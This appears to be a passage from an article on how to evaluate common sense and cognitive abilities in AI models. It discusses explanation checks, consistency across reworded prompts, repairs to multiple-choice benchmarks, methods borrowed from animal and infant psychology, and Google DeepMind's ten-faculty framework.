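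Asking for an explanation can reveal when a model got the right answer for the wrong reason. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test of this with colored-grid puzzles, each about a basic concept such as inside and outside. The solver must work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. Mitchell's group also asked for the rule in words.

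When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, a model instead found a pattern in the numbers that stood for the colors. Accuracy alone would have overstated how well the models grasped the concepts.

A model's explanation may have little to do with how it reached its answer. Mitchell argues that this wasn't a serious problem here, because the stated rules nearly always matched the grids the models produced, including the wrong ones. Everyday questions rarely allow this check, because the reason given for an answer doesn't usually determine the answer the way a rule about shapes determines a grid. For example, "passing the test ended Ash's worry" is a good reason to choose "relieved", but it doesn't rule out "proud".

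### Giving the right answer every time

Consistency is easier to check than an explanation. *Humanity's First Exam* groups its 544 prompts into 136 families, each with one original question and three variations. The five best models got 96% to 98% of individual prompts right, but on average they got all four right in only 85.8% of the families. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this measure, with 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

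Most of this drop is expected because a model must get four prompts right instead of one. A model that gets each prompt right 97% of the time, and makes errors at random, would get all four right 89% of the time (0.97⁴). If the errors were concentrated in a few families, the drop would be much smaller. The best models therefore seem to slip occasionally on many kinds of task, rather than fail consistently at a few. A person who made random errors on 3% of the prompts would show the same drop.

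The exam is also weak evidence about common sense, because only four of the 136 families test commonsense and physical reasoning. Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers.

Researchers can apply the same idea to tests with fixed options. The testing company Artificial Analysis does this in its index for decision models, which choose between given options. It checks whether a model makes the same decision when the options are moved or reworded, and whether it responds correctly when the question is negated.

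### Should researchers replace multiple choice or repair it?

In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) argue mainly for replacing multiple-choice questions with ones that models answer and explain in their own words. Multiple-choice questions can't test writing, are a poor fit for subjective questions, and don't fully test what a model knows. They also don't resemble how people use language models, since someone who asks a chatbot for advice doesn't usually supply a list of possible answers.

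The main argument against replacing multiple-choice questions with free-text ones is that free text is harder to score. Checking a chosen option against a key takes almost no effort, while judging free text takes people or another language model, and both make mistakes. Simple automatic measures are not a good substitute, as tests on ART showed.

Balepur and colleagues don't want to abandon multiple choice altogether, and they recommend several repairs that exam writers already use. One is to follow written guidelines for good questions. Another is to discourage guessing. A common exam rule does this by subtracting points for wrong answers:

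score = right answers − wrong answers / (number of options − 1)

Someone who guesses on 90 three-option questions will get about 30 right and 60 wrong, for a score of about zero. But if models answer every question, this rule only rescales their accuracy and can't change their rankings. It becomes useful when models can decline to answer, because it then rewards them for recognizing when they are uncertain.

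They also recommend item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If *θ* equals *b*, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The method can help benchmark builders pick harder questions and find bad ones. If weak models do better on a question than strong ones, *a* is negative, which suggests the answer key may be wrong.

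Balepur and colleagues, who built BenchMarker, found that models scored higher on contaminated items. But they consider bad writing the most important flaw to fix, because it is common and lowers scores.

Open questions need to be written as carefully as multiple-choice ones. If the context doesn't show whether Ash feels relieved or proud, removing the answer options won't make the question clearer. Repaired multiple-choice tests are probably good enough for quick comparisons between small models, but claiming that a model understands everyday situations requires evidence from answers the model wrote itself.

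### Borrowing methods from the study of animals and babies

Psychologists who study animals and babies can't simply ask them what they understand. Mitchell thinks AI researchers should learn from their methods, and gives six principles:

1. Be aware of the human tendency to see human qualities in animals and machines.
2. Doubt your own explanations as well as other people's, and run control experiments to test alternatives.
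3. Vary the test items to see whether the ability holds up.
4. Be curious about how the test-taker reaches its answers.
5. Distinguish between lacking an ability and failing to show it for some unrelated reason.
6. Study the errors, and take negative results seriously.

Her main example of a control experiment is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1904, an official investigation concluded the ability was real. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then showed that the horse failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when it couldn't see the questioner's face. It had been reading facial expressions to know when to stop tapping. Testing a model on HellaSwag without the context is the same kind of control, because it removes the information the model is supposed to need.

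Such checks can take a long time. A 2007 experiment seemed to show that babies prefer a puppet that helps another puppet climb a hill over one that pushes it down. In 2012, other researchers noticed that the climber had bounced at the top in the helping scenes, and found that babies seemed to prefer the bouncing. In 2024, a much larger study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

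AI researchers can't wait 17 years for results on a model that will be obsolete within one. Mitchell complains that people dismiss negative results because the models tested soon become obsolete. But a flaw in a benchmark, such as answers that can be guessed without the question, can also affect the scores of models released after the flaw was found.

The fifth principle can also work in a model's favor. Mitchell cites a 2024 experiment in which small language models gave higher probabilities to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, but did badly when asked to judge grammar. Low scores on a commonsense test could similarly come from trouble with the answer format.

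### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a full set of tests based on research into human thinking. It divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic, such as memory and attention, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

Common sense isn't one of the ten. The table shows where its parts appear among them and which benchmarks roughly match those parts. The framework doesn't make these matches, except that it cites the ART paper in its definition of abduction.

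| Part of common sense | Faculty | Closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing everyday facts about causes, time, space and objects | Memory | CommonsenseQA |
| Finding the most likely explanation | Reasoning | ART |
| Using everyday knowledge to solve practical problems | Problem solving | PIQA |
| Understanding what people believe, feel and intend | Social cognition | Social IQa |

Splitting common sense up like this makes it harder to confuse different abilities that share a name, a mistake psychologists call the jingle fallacy. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), a report on a workshop about measuring AI, gives "common sense" as one example of a term that can mislead in this way. The workshop's participants couldn't agree on how to define reasoning in AI, or even on whether machines can reason.

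*A Definition of AGI* gives commonsense knowledge 2 of its 100 points. Burnell and colleagues instead compare a system with people on each faculty and report the share of people it outperforms. By their standard, a system that falls below the median person on even one faculty has a significant weakness, however well it does on the others.

The proposed human baseline is a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high school education, which would be much better than the crowdworkers and small groups used for most commonsense benchmarks. These adults would do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The education requirement is a little odd for common sense, which nearly everyone is supposed to share, but the sample must also suit tests of mathematics and other school subjects.

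Ranking a system against people works badly on very easy tests. If more than half of the people sampled answered all 50 questions correctly, a single wrong answer would put a system below the median. Burnell and colleagues recommend tasks of varied difficulty. This would help, but harder questions may test something other than what nearly everyone knows.

The framework's definition of reasoning is also in tension with its purpose. The framework is supposed to judge what a system can do, not how it does it, but the definition typically excludes automatic pattern matching. A system could pass every reasoning test by matching patterns, and accuracy alone wouldn't reveal this.

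So far, the framework is a plan, and its example profiles describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say there are large gaps in the available tests of social cognition, the area Social IQa was meant to cover. They are working with other researchers on new tests, which they want to keep private so models can't train on them.

### Comparing the four approaches

| Approach | Cost | Reliability of scoring | Resistance to memorization | Closeness to real use |
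|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trick questions | Low | High if the key is sound | Low once a question becomes famous | Natural requests, but unusual situations |
| Spread of human answers | About $15 per question for the human answers | Moderate, and poor for wrong proportions | Moderate, since a model would have to learn the whole spread | Open answers, but users rarely want 100 of them |
| Explanations and reworded items | Several answers per question, plus judges for explanations | High for consistency, lower for explanations | High if the rewordings are new | Fairly close |
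| Sets of psychological tests | High, because of large human samples and outside checks | Depends on the task | High while the tests stay private | Narrow tasks by design |

Memorization is a particular risk for trick questions because people like to share them. Models do best on BrainBench's exponential growth questions, with an average score of 95%. Tang suggests that they were trained on many classic examples, such as lily pads that double in area every day. Models could also memorize the answer to the rental car question. A model trained on enough discussions of it would say to drive, but might still give bad advice about a situation nobody has discussed online.

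Private tests avoid this, but outsiders can't check them for faults the way Mousavi and colleagues checked Social IQa. Burnell and colleagues therefore want an independent organization to audit both the tasks and the results. These audits would add to the cost of an approach that is already the most expensive.

None of the four approaches shows how a system behaves in an actual job, where it may have to remember instructions, use tools and notice problems over several hours. Burnell and colleagues say anyone deploying a system still has to test it on the work it will do. They expect weaknesses in the ten faculties to cause trouble in practice, but acknowledge that researchers still need to show this.
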